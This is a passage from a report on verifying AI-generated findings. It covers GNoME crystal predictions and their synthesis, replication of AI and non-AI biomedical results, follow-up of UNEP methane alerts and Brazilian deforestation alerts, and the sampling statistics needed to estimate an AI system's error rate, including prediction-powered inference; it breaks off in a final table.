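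Google DeepMind still gave the figure of 736 in October 2024, in slides by Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers. The slides also mention new chloride compounds that chemists made with the help of GNoME's predictions. Later work has reported a few matches but no new total. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 GNoME structures that match crystals in the main database of known structures. These may overlap with the 736, so the two numbers shouldn't be added.

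Some critics also dispute the value of the predictions. Two quoted by the trade publication The Stack argued that a large fraction of GNoME's entries have structures that chemists already knew, and that the work "does not report any new materials". Part of their objection is to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for compounds that have some use. The distinction matters for counting tests, because making a crystal shows only that it can exist, and finding out whether it would improve a battery takes further experiments.

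Nobody would want to make all 381,000, so several teams have tried to identify which predictions are worth testing. Xin and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a structure can be made, and it predicted that 92,310 of 554,054 GNoME candidates, about 17%, could be. It predicted the same for 11 of the 17 structures that people are known to have made. If that 65% sensitivity is typical, the screen rejects about a third of the crystals that could be made.

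Better calculations can remove many false claims before any laboratory test. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rechecked 894 crystals that an earlier automated search, not GNoME, had reported as stable. They set aside 142 that contained rare-earth elements, which are hard to calculate, and removed errors, duplicates and crystals already in a standard database. Of the 603 that remained, only 298 were still stable when the team compared them with a fuller list of competing compounds.

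A claim that a compound is stable can fail because of another compound that nobody had thought of when the claim was made. For example, a compound of vanadium with five bromine atoms looked stable against the compounds in the standard database. But the same search had also predicted a better compound with three bromine atoms and one with four, and once An and colleagues included those, the five-bromine compound was no longer stable.

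Next they simulated how the atoms would vibrate and move when heated, which left 166 crystals. A more accurate energy calculation reduced these to 109. Based on these computations alone, they recommend 25 of the 109 as the best ones to make. GNoME's predictions did better in a similar recalculation, in which 84% of the simpler compounds stayed stable, though the two groups of crystals aren't directly comparable.

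### Hit rates, time and price

A laboratory with a good shortlist can make the crystals quickly. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of GNoME and two other databases for compounds that nobody seemed to have made. The researchers, most of whom work for the French company Altrove, found several hundred that looked easy to make, tried 16 and succeeded with 7. The experiments took three days. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 20% to 70%.

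At that pace, one team would need almost 200 years to try all 381,000 GNoME crystals once, but only five days for a shortlist of 25. These estimates are optimistic, because Prein and colleagues chose compounds that looked easy to make. The nine failures are also harder to interpret than the seven successes. One success shows that a crystal can be made, but a failure may only mean that the team's predicted recipe was wrong, so ruling out a crystal may take many attempts.

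In drug design, much of the published evidence covers successes. Drug Target Review (2026) describes several AI-designed molecules that passed laboratory tests early in 2026. One is a short protein fragment that kills *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. In mice, an ointment containing it reduced the number of drug-resistant bacteria about 300-fold when researchers applied it preventively. A mirror-image version reduced them about 23-fold in established infections. Another team used AI to redesign a gene-editing protein, and some versions cut DNA up to 50 times faster than the natural one.

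These are real tests with large effects, but the round-up doesn't give the number of designs each team made and tested. A 50-fold improvement could be the best result from 10 designs or from 10,000. Without that number, a laboratory can't calculate a hit rate or estimate how many tests it would have to pay for to get one working molecule.

Spending money can also reduce the time each test takes. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its operation is AI drug design. It became fast by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This supports Google DeepMind's case for investing in laboratories. It also means that testing is slow partly because of how it is organized, which a company or a government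 can change.

### What it takes to repeat an experiment

The tests described so far were first tests, usually run by the people who made the claim or by their partners. An independent replication is a repeat by a laboratory that had no part in the original work. It matters because the first team may have missed a mistake or been lucky, and because teams are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Two large projects, both about claims that people made without AI, show how hard replication is.

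*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Between 2013 and 2020, the project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, or about seven a year.

The project required outside experts to approve each plan before laboratory work began, and only 87 of the 193 experiments got that far. None of the original descriptions had enough detail to write a plan from, so the team had to question the original authors about every experiment. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or never replied. The team also needed original data to work out how many animals or samples to use, and for 68% of the experiments it got none. For 136 experiments it needed special materials,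 such as a particular line of cells, and the authors were willing to share them for only 94.

Problems in the laboratory stopped many of the rest. Two-thirds of the approved plans needed changes once the experiments had started, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the 11 papers whose replications were never finished. For four of them, the replications had begun but produced no results, and the others ran into technical problems partway through.

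Poor records were therefore as much of an obstacle as scarce laboratories. Records may be easier to improve for AI-generated claims, since a system like Co-Scientist writes down the experiment it proposes. But a replicator needs to know what the laboratory actually did, including last-minute substitutions like those in the Robin study.

*The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, 2019) describes a project to measure how reliable Brazil's biomedical research is, rather than to check influential papers. The plan was to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in three laboratories each. Results were expected in 2021 but came out in 2025.

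According to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs*, between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on what counts as success. A strict test might require a statistically significant effect in the new data, while a looser one might require only that the old and new results be compatible. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* explains that the cancer project faced the same difficulty and used seven methods. The journal eLife has since reviewed the Brazilian work and published it as *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), with an assessment that calls the evidence convincing.

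eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reports a grant of about $275,000 for the Brazilian project's experiments. With 60 to 100 experiments, each repeated in three laboratories, that is roughly $900 to $1,500 per repeat. The true cost was probably higher, because the laboratories already had staff and equipment.

If AI-generated findings held up only as often as the Brazilian ones, one or two of the four leukaemia drugs that passed their first test would pass again. That rate may not apply to Co-Scientist's leukaemia tests, because *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* covers only three common experimental methods and original papers from one country. But a first success is not enough to show that a finding will hold up.

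### Which AI results have others confirmed?

Gottweis and colleagues write that "independent" laboratory experiments verified Co-Scientist's hypotheses. The experiments were independent of the AI system, since the evidence came from living cells, but not of the people making the claim. Peltz and Guan, who led the liver work, are also co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, and 12 of the liver paper's 21 authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither the published accounts of the liver and leukaemia results nor Prein and colleagues' report on their seven compounds describes a repeat by an unconnected laboratory.

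The 736 GNoME crystals come closest to independent confirmation, because the chemists who made them had no stake in the predictions. The bacterial result comes almost as close, since the experiments behind it didn't depend on Co-Scientist, but Penadés, who ran the comparison, later co-authored the paper about it.

In both cases scientists did the work for their own reasons, and the AI developers could use the results for free. That can't happen with a drug or a crystal that nobody else was already studying. To repeat the vorinostat experiment, someone would have to get the same engineered stem cells from Stanford and pay for the work, and the most likely reward would be a paper confirming what another team has already published.

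## What happens after a satellite system raises an alert?

A gas leak continues until somebody closes the valve, whereas a laboratory can ignore an AI-generated drug candidate with little harm. Governments also employ people to deal with leaks and illegal forest clearing, so a satellite alert has an obvious recipient, unlike most untested hypotheses. After software finds something in an image, an analyst reviews it, a government or company gets a notice, someone investigates, and a repair or a penalty may follow. Alerts can pile up at any of these stages, and only some stages need a person at the site.

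### From image to notice

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) to find large releases of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from oil and gas sites. The International Energy Agency's 2026 guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, explains how it works. Satellites that cover wide areas identify regions with unusually high methane. Higher-resolution satellites, with pixels about 30 metres across, then trace the gas to a particular site.

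An AI model scans every new image for possible plumes. At least two analysts independently review each plume it flags. They look for clouds, smoke or ground features that could have caused a false detection, and check whether the plume fits the wind direction and the site's history. Analysts then use databases of oil and gas facilities to work out who probably operates the site.

According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets the analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. AI-assisted work had already picked out 80–85% of confirmed detections before the experts reviewed them. The rest presumably came from people looking at the images themselves. The model's true detection rate could be below 80%, because nobody can count the plumes that both it and the analysts missed.

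A person reviews every notice, and the analysts seem to be keeping up, since notices usually go out one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume. The review is quick because analysts work at a screen, but it relies largely on the same image that the model used.

The table gives the latest totals, from UNRIC, the IEA, Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

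| Stage | Total |
|---|---|
| Satellite observations analysed since 2023 | More than 1.3 million |
| Plumes detected at oil and gas sites | More than 10,000 |
| Notices sent | More than 5,000 |
| Notices answered | About 13% |
| Sources confirmed as stopped | 46, in 13 countries |

The rows count different things. Most satellite observations contain no large plume, so the drop from the first row to the second isn't a backlog. A notice can cover several plumes, and one leaking site can lead to several notices, so 46 in 5,000 is not the success rate of UNEP's notices. But a backlog does form after the notices are sent, because most go unanswered.

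### What counts as an answer

UNEP's 2024 methane report, *Invisible but not unseen*, gave a response rate of 1% for more than 1,200 notified plumes. By October 2025 the rate had reached 12%, and UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). Global Issues reported the newest figure, 13%, in July 2026, so the rate has hardly changed since October 2025.

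UNEP counts a response when someone gives it information about the particular plume. A company that writes back to say it released the gas on purpose has therefore responded. If a company fixes a leak without telling anyone, UNEP counts no response. The IEA adds that a response doesn't necessarily mean anyone took action. News reports sometimes confuse responding with acting. Global Issues' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025), for example, described companies and governments as "acting on" about 12% of alerts.

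The number of stopped sources is closer to what matters. The IEA reports that UNEP had confirmed 25 cases by the end of 2025, and Baker (2026), in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, gives 41 by May 2026. Only six of those 41 stopped in 2026, so much of the increase probably comes from late confirmations or a different way of counting. Sustainability Online reports five more between June and November.

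UNEP treats a source as stopped when later satellite images no longer show a plume. This is a cheap way to check a repair, but satellites can miss leaks of less than about 100 kilograms an hour, so a smaller leak may remain. A plume's disappearance also doesn't show that the alert caused it. The largest source to stop in early 2026 was a flare in Iraq, and according to Baker it stopped because the operators had moved gas production to a newer facility. But in Algeria, Global Issues credits an alert with the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. After so long, it seems unlikely that somebody happened to fix it just then for another reason.

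### Too few inspectors or too little interest?

Operators can sometimes answer a notice without sending an inspector. The IEA advises them to check their own records first, such as maintenance logs and data from control equipment, and to visit the site if the records don't explain the plume.

There aren't many notices either. The total rose from about 3,500 in October 2025 to about 5,000 in June 2026, or roughly 190 a month, an average of about six for each of the 33 countries. Baker reports that the United States received alerts about 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country. That is still only about one a day in a country with a very large oil and gas industry. The US response rate was 2%.

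Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered all of their alerts that year. The IEA also puts Yemen's response rate close to 100%, despite its long civil war. Countries that receive few alerts can answer them more easily, so these rates aren't a fair ranking of effort. Still, if a shortage of inspectors were the main reason alerts go unanswered, we would expect Yemen to have a lower response rate than the United States.

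Some notices go unanswered for clerical reasons. UNEP asks each government to name a focal point, a person or office that receives the notices. If a government hasn't named one, UNEP sends the notice to the country's representative to UNEP and hopes it reaches somebody who can contact the operator. According to the IEA, countries with a focal point respond to notices about nearly a third of their sources. The 14 countries without one respond to 2% of notices, and nine of them have never responded.

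Naming a focal point costs very little, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because governments that care about methane are more likely to name one. Two-thirds of the sources in countries with a focal point still get no response. The IEA recommends giving focal points the legal power to demand an answer from the operator, a power that adding inspectors wouldn't provide.

In the United States, the problem looks more like a lack of will. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that in October 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would propose ending its Super Emitter Program. Satellites will keep detecting large leaks with or without the programme, under which outside groups report such leaks and operators have to deal with them.

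UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, takes a similar view of the unanswered alerts and told UN News that inaction "is a choice". But UNEP's plan is partly about capacity. It wants countries to respond to 80% of alerts by 2030, a level that only ten had reached by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). The charity Bloomberg Philanthropies is paying for some of this work, which includes helping governments learn to interpret and respond to alerts. Lack of interest and poor organization seem to explain most of the unanswered alerts, while skills and equipment matter more once a government has decided to respond.

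### At the site

Some investigations need very little equipment. The IEA describes an operator in Kazakhstan who found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam, and quickly repaired it. Yemen's national oil and gas company found several leaking valves. It repaired or replaced some of them with the resources it had, but the other repairs had to wait for more.

A visit doesn't always settle whether the alert was right. Many releases are brief, so an inspector who arrives a week later and finds nothing hasn't shown that the satellite was wrong. The IEA tells officials that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong", but it gives no error rate, and late visits would be a poor way to measure one.

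Inspectors can also find out whether the operator is telling the truth. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, officials visited a site after a MARS notice and found that the company had released gas without burning it, contrary to what it had first reported. They gave the company two days to produce a permit and ten days to stop the practice and install a remote ignition system. Within a few weeks, satellite images showed a working flare and no more methane, which confirmed the repair without a second visit. A response rate counts false answers as well as honest ones, so a country could reach UNEP's 80% target without anyone checking what the operators say.

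### What Brazil's 65% measures

Brazil's deforestation alerts appear to get far more attention. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, collects alerts from several satellite detection systems, then confirms each one and redraws its boundary using high-resolution images. Its annual deforestation report, *RAD 2025 Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026), lists 46,170 alerts for 2025, covering 984,794 hectares. It reports that 65% of the cleared land had an official action or permit, up from 5% in the 2019 edition.

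The 65% figure covers all clearing from 2019 to 2025 and includes land that the owner had permission to clear, so it is not the share of 2025's clearing that led to enforcement. Mongabay (2026) correctly compares 5% in 2019 with 65% for the whole seven years. Readers can use the report's national totals to separate permits from enforcement.

| Land cleared in 2019–2025 | Share of area |
|---|---|
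| Overlaps with an enforcement action | 42.0% |
| Overlaps with a clearing permit | 29.2% |
| Overlaps with either or both | 64.6% |
| Overlaps with neither | 35.4% |

Enforcement therefore reached 42% of the cleared area, not 65%. This is still much more than one would guess from the methane figures. But agencies have had years to act on land cleared in 2019 and only months for land cleared in late 2025, so the share for recent clearing may well be lower. The figure also measures only overlap on a map, which doesn't show that the alert prompted the action.

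Enforcement varies widely between states, although MapBiomas covers them all. In Amazonas, a huge state with few roads, 82% of the cleared area overlaps with an enforcement action, compared with 13% in Maranhão, which lost more native vegetation than any other state in 2025. Permits account for some of the difference, since 41% of the cleared area in Maranhão has a permit and almost none in Amazonas does. But more than half of the cleared area in Maranhão has neither a permit nor an enforcement action. If the difficulty of reaching the land were the main limit on enforcement, Amazonas should have less of it than Maranhão.

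### Enforcement without a visit

Agencies can act in remote places partly because they don't always have to go there. Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, can impose an *embargo*, an order not to use a piece of land, from an office. Slides that Agostinho presented as Ibama's president describe the process. Staff compare the official deforestation map with clearing permits and earlier embargoes. Where they find illegal clearing, they embargo the land, publish a notice, and tell the occupiers to leave and remove their cattle. One such operation embargoed 3,824 areas totalling 57,800 hectares, an average of about 15 hectares each.

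MapBiomas' totals don't show how many actions involved a visit, because they combine embargoes, fines and other enforcement in one category. The remote operation covered an area equal to about 1% of the 4.6 million hectares with any enforcement action. The share enforced remotely could be higher, since this was a single operation and officials may also have issued other embargoes and fines from an office.

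Counts from individual agencies suggest that site visits are rare compared with alerts. Ibama issued 3,976 infraction notices between August 2024 and July 2025, according to Brasil de Fato's *Uneven Progress* (2025). That is less than a tenth of the number of alerts MapBiomas confirmed for 2025, though state agencies also issue notices and one notice can cover several alerts. AgriBrasilis' *Environmental Report Brazil & Latin America* (2026) describes an operation in the small Amazon state of Acre that inspected 94 alerts in its first stage. Officers embargoed about 685 hectares and seized 24 cubic metres of illegal timber, so they clearly visited at least some of the sites.

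São Paulo has kept field inspection routine. Its environment department (SEMIL, 2026) automated the detection of clearing in 2022, after losing operational staff during the pandemic. Officials compare each detected change with government records and send a report to the environmental police, who inspect the land and report back. In 2025 the department doubled the area it monitors. Unless the police can also make more visits, new reports will have to wait for inspection.

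### What images and records can settle

Images taken before and after a clearing usually show that the trees have gone, how large the area is, and roughly when it happened. Many of the legal questions can then be answered from records. MapBiomas looks for signs of illegality by checking whether the land has a clearing permit and whether it is already under embargo. It also checks for overlap with conservation areas, Indigenous territories and the parts of a farm that the owner must leave uncleared. It found at least one sign in 96% of the 2025 alerts, and those alerts made up 89% of the cleared area. Instituto Centro de Vida's *Unauthorized Deforestation continues to be the norm in the Brazilian Amazon* (2025) similarly found that almost 90% of the clearing in the Brazilian Amazon that year had no authorization.

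These conclusions depend on the records being complete. If an agency issues a permit but doesn't add it to the database, legal clearing will look illegal, and a sharper image won't correct the mistake.

Images and records are much weaker evidence of who did the clearing. In 2025, 85.7% of the cleared area was on registered rural properties, so officials could at least look up a name, but a tenant or trespasser could have cleared the land instead of the registered holder. Mongabay reports that clearing in the Batelão Indigenous territory in Mato Grosso rose from about 5.5 hectares in 2024 to more than 567 in 2025. One of the territory's leaders said that soy, cotton and corn farms had taken over the land and that Indigenous people couldn't get in. Blaming the people with a claim to that land would mean accusing the victims. Neighbours often know who was responsible, which is one argument for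 paying local people to monitor forests, as a trial in Peru did.

The IEA warns that a methane alert may name the wrong operator, and advises officials to contact other companies nearby if the named company says the site isn't theirs. An image of a plume also can't show whether a valve failed or somebody opened it.

An embargo applies to the land, so Ibama can impose one before it knows who cleared the trees, but a fine has to name a person or company. A satellite can show that an embargoed field is still green, but to enforce embargoes Ibama had to send officers to the land, where they seized cattle in one operation and 52 farm machines and 72 tonnes of soy in another.

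## How many checks are enough to know the error rate?

Estimating how often an AI system is wrong takes far fewer checks than confirming every claim. For example, the International Energy Agency gives no error rate for satellite methane detections, but promptly checking a few hundred randomly chosen plumes would be enough to estimate it.

The cases to check have to be chosen at random, because the methods below all need a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance above zero of being checked. Samples picked for convenience have their own problems.

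### Where 385 comes from

Suppose checkers draw n cases at random and find that the AI system is wrong about a share p of them. Another random sample would give a slightly different share. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. If the checkers want a margin of error e, they can turn this around to find the number of checks:

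n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The checkers don't know p yet, so they have to guess it. The cautious guess is 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 checks.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* arrived at its 385 sample points in Maine this way. The map's accuracy turned out to be far from 50%, so the margin of error was about 2 percentage points instead of the planned 5.

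Higher precision soon gets expensive, since halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

| Margin of error | Checks if p is near 50% | Checks if p is near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 73 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 457 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 1,825 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of cases, so the sample doesn't need to grow as the number of AI claims grows. The total matters only when the sample would be a large part of it. For example, 278 checks are enough for 1,000 cases.

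But 385 checks are enough for only one group. Measuring the error rate in each of ten regions to within 5 points takes 3,850. The Maine sample contained only 61 points that the human readers considered cultivated, so an estimate that the map finds about 85% of farmland would have a margin of about 9 points. The team also drew all its points from a single block of about 11 by 9 kilometres, chosen for its high share of farmland, so the 2-point margin applies only to that block.

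### When errors are rare

The formula doesn't work if every check comes back correct. In that case p is zero, so the margin is also zero, which wrongly implies that the checks proved the system never makes a mistake.

A better approach is to calculate how high the error rate could be even if the checks find no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 checks, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So after 300 checks without an error, the checkers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly the same limit.

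If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, checkers need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Finding one error in 3,000 checks still leaves the rate uncertain, because that result is consistent with any rate from less than 0.001% to about 0.19%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its size takes about 15,000 checks.

When errors are this rare, the checkers' own mistakes become a serious problem. A checker who wrongly rejects one correct claim in 100 would report about 30 false errors in 3,000 checks, along with about 3 real ones. The two readers in Maine initially disagreed about nearly 9% of the points. A single reader like that could not confirm an error rate of 0.1%, however many points they checked, so the money would be better spent on a more reliable check.

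### How to split 400 visits

In the earlier example, the AI system flagged 2,000 of the 100,000 forest sites. It was right about 1,600 of those and missed 490 clearings among the other 98,000, so the true total is 2,090 clearings. Suppose inspectors know only the number of flagged sites and can afford 400 visits to estimate the total.

If they choose 400 sites purely at random, they will find about 8 clearings, and each will represent 250 in the estimate. Finding 5 would give an estimate of 1,250, and finding 12 would give 3,000. The margin of error is about ±1,400, or two-thirds of the true total.

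A stratified sample does better. The inspectors draw one random sample from the flagged sites and another from the unflagged sites, estimate the clearings in each group, and add the two estimates. For a group of N sites with n visits and a share p cleared, the squared standard error is N² × p(1 − p) ÷ n. With 200 visits to each group, this comes to:

- flagged: 2,000² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 = 3,200
- unflagged: 98,000² × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 200 ≈ 238,900

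The square root of the sum is 492, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±960. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sites, so the inspectors should move visits there. The best split makes each group's visits proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). This product is 800 for the flagged sites and about 6,900 for the unflagged ones, so they get 41 and 359 visits.

| Design | Flagged visits | Unflagged visits | Margin for the total |
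|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 8 | About 392 | ±1,400 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 200 | 200 | ±960 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 8 | 392 | ±880 |
| Stratified, best split | 41 | 359 | ±760 |

The simple random sample and the proportional one have nearly the same mix of sites but very different margins of error. In the simple random sample, the number of flagged sites varies by chance, and each extra one adds about 200 clearings to the estimate. The proportional sample removes this variation by using the known number of flagged sites.

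Nine-tenths of the budget goes to unflagged sites, where the inspectors will almost always find standing trees, because that group is so large that a small change in its rate matters a lot. If 1% of unflagged sites had been cleared instead of 0.5%, there would be 490 more clearings in total, whereas if the system's precision were 85% instead of 80%, there would be only 100 more.

The best split depends on rates that the inspectors don't know in advance, but a rough guess is enough. Inspectors who expected 2% of the unflagged sites to be cleared, four times the true share, would make 22 flagged and 378 unflagged visits and still get a margin of about ±770. What the inspectors want to estimate matters more than the accuracy of their guess. With only 41 visits to flagged sites, they would know the system's precision to within 12 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points if they made 200. If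 an unflagged site costs four times as much to visit as a flagged one, the best ratio of unflagged to flagged visits is half as large.

These margins are useful for planning, but they can mislead once the results are in. On average, inspectors would find fewer than two clearings in 359 unflagged visits, and they have a 1 in 6 chance of finding none. If they found none, they would estimate about 1,600 clearings, and the usual formula would give a misleadingly small margin. Dividing 3 by 359 shows that they couldn't rule out about 800 missed clearings.

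Inspectors can find more misses by checking where misses are likely. For rare kinds of land, Sialelli and colleagues recommend sampling the area just around the places the map has flagged as a separate group, because misses are most common there. Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, did this for a map of crops that grow on trees and other woody plants, such as coffee and oil palm, which cover less than 1% of the continent. People reading detailed images found missed tree crops at 46 of 580 points (8%) near the mapped plantations and at 4 of 1,732 points (0.2%) farther away. The nearby area extended up to 300 metres from the plantations in Brazil and up to 2 kilometres in some other countries.

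In the forest example, suppose half of the 490 missed clearings were among 5,000 sites next to flagged ones. Treating those sites as a third group would reduce the best margin from ±760 to about ±650, with no extra visits.

### Counting each check for what it represents

When inspectors visit a larger share of the sites in some groups than in others, rates calculated from the combined counts are misleading. With 200 visits each to flagged and unflagged sites, they would typically find 160 clearings among the flagged sites and 1 among the unflagged. The combined counts would suggest that 40% of sites are cleared (161 of 400), when the true share is 2.1%. They would also suggest that the system has a sensitivity of 99%, because it flagged 160 of the 161 clearings found.

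*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each checked case as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Here, each flagged site had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts as 10 sites, and each unflagged site had a 1 in 490 chance, so it counts as 490. The estimated total number of clearings is 160 × 10 + 1 × 490 = 2,090, and the estimated sensitivity is 1,600 ÷ 2,090, or 77%. Both estimates are exactly right because the sample happened to be typical. If the inspectors had found two unflagged clearings instead of one, the estimated total would have been 2,580.

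The effect can be just as large on real maps. The South American map appears to find about 95% of tree crops when the sample points are unweighted, but Jiang and colleagues estimate 66% after weighting by area. Much of the difference comes from four points far from any mapped plantation, where the map missed tree crops. Each point sampled in such areas represents about a million hectares, on average across the continent, so the four misses represent about 4 million hectares, equal to almost half of the 8.7 million that the map shows.

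Jiang and colleagues corrected the mapped area separately for each country where tree crops covered more than 0.5% of the land. This raised the total for those countries from 7.87 million hectares to 9.91 million, with a margin of error of 2.08 million. Elsewhere tree crops were too rare for a reliable correction, so the team multiplied the mapped area by 1.26, the ratio between those two totals. This assumes that the map misses the same share of tree crops in countries that grow few of them, but the share may well be different.

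Weighting the sample cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. If inspectors never visit sites more than a day's walk from a road, their visits don't represent those sites.

### Using the AI's answers in the estimate

A stratified sample uses the AI system's answers to decide where to check, but the answers can also go directly into the estimate. Suppose a map covers every parcel of farmland in a province and labels 30% as maize. That figure would be too high if the map labels other crops as maize more often than it misses maize. As Sialelli and colleagues point out, counting more pixels doesn't reduce a bias like this. A government could rely on 400 random field checks alone, but it would lose the accurate information in the map.

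Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

estimate = average AI prediction for all cases + average of (truth − prediction) for the checked cases

Suppose the 400 checks find 24 parcels wrongly mapped as maize and 8 maize parcels that the map missed. Each wrongly mapped parcel counts as −1, each missed one as +1, and the other 368 as 0. The average is (8 − 24) ÷ 400, or −4 percentage points, which lowers the estimated share of maize from 30% to 26%.

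The margin of error now depends on how much the map's errors vary from parcel to parcel:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of checks)

The map is wrong about 32 of 400 parcels, so the variance of the errors is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the margin is ±2.7 points. Without the map, the variance is that of maize itself, 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924, and the margin is ±4.3 points. The ratio of the two variances is 0.0784 / 0.1924 = 0.41, so about 163 checks with the map would be as precise as 400 without it.

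This calculation assumes that the AI system has made a prediction for every parcel. If it has processed only a random sample of them, the average prediction is uncertain too, so Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term equal to the variance of the predictions divided by the number of parcels processed. This term has little effect when the system has processed many thousands of parcels.

The method is older than its name. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection. They mainly extended the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, for predictions from any AI model. Anyone planning checks can also use the methods survey statisticians have already worked out for dividing them among groups.

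The correction and the stratified sample use the same information, so their gains don't simply add up. In the forest example, applying the correction to a simple random sample of 400 would reduce the margin from ±1,400 to about ±920, which is still wider than the margin from the best stratified sample. Combining the two methods wouldn't help if the AI system only answered yes or no, because every prediction in the flagged group would be the same. It would help if the system gave scores that distinguished likely clearings from unlikely ones within each group.

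### When the gain vanishes

The correction reduces the margin only if the AI system's errors vary less than what it predicts. Suppose the province still has 26% maize, but the map is wrong about 77 of the 400 checked parcels, with false and missed maize about equally common. The margin is then ±4.3 points, the same as without the map. With 120 wrong parcels, it grows to ±5.4 points, so the government would do better to ignore the map. To address this risk, *PPI++* (2023) proposes multiplying the predictions by a number between 0 and 1 before using them.

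A multiplier of 1 gives the original method, and a multiplier of 0 uses only the checks. The checked sample shows which value produces the smallest margin. In the first maize example, that value is about 0.77, and the margin falls from ±2.7 to ±2.5. If the predictions are useless, the multiplier shrinks towards 0.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports that in large samples this tuned version is never worse than the checks alone. In small samples it can be worse, because the multiplier is itself an estimate. The paper cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth is greater than 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. With 27 checks, the correlation has to be above 0.2.

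The checked cases also have to be new to the AI system. If its developers trained it on the same 400 parcels, it will probably be more accurate on those than on the rest of the province, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues tested this with house prices predicted from satellite images and found that reusing the training data produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. One way to avoid this is to split the checked cases into parts and correct each part with a model trained on the others.

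A correction that is right on average can still leave comparisons wrong. Suppose the map overstates maize by 8 points in the northern half of the province and not at all in the equally large southern half. Subtracting the average error of 4 points from both halves leaves the north 4 points too high and the south 4 points too low, so the difference between them is still wrong by 8 points. Mozer derives this result for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, and shows that more checks don't reduce the bias. Correcting each half separately would remove the bias, but each correction would be based on only 200 checks.

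### Neighbouring sites

AI systems often make the same mistake across a whole area, for example by confusing two crops throughout a valley. A sample of sites chosen individually at random is still valid, because its accuracy depends on how the checkers chose the sites, not on how the errors are arranged. But to save on travel, surveyors like to visit several neighbouring sites on one trip.

Checking sites close together gives less information about the error rate than checking the same number of scattered sites. If a team visits 20 places and checks 20 sites at each, and the correlation between errors at the same place is 0.2, the 400 checks give only about as much information as 83 independent ones (400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2)). For an error rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from ±5 percentage points to almost ±11. Clustering can still be worthwhile if each check costs less than about a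 fifth as much as a check at a scattered site.

A more serious problem arises when checkers are more likely to reach some places than others and nobody knows by how much. Shirota (2026) proves in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that the correction stays unbiased if each place's chance of being checked is known, however the errors are spread across the map. When those chances are unknown, a 95% confidence interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time, and extra checks can make this worse.

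Shirota demonstrated this with 2,665 sites in Estonia where the European land survey had recorded whether there was woodland. The aim was to estimate how the share of woodland changes from west to east. The true change is a rise of 2.9 percentage points per 100 kilometres. A satellite map of tree cover supplied the predictions. Shirota hid the survey's answers and then revealed random subsets of them, 2,000 times for each sample size. A site's chance of being revealed depended on the map and on how far east the site was.

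| Average number of checks | How often one method's 95% intervals contained the truth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93.1% |
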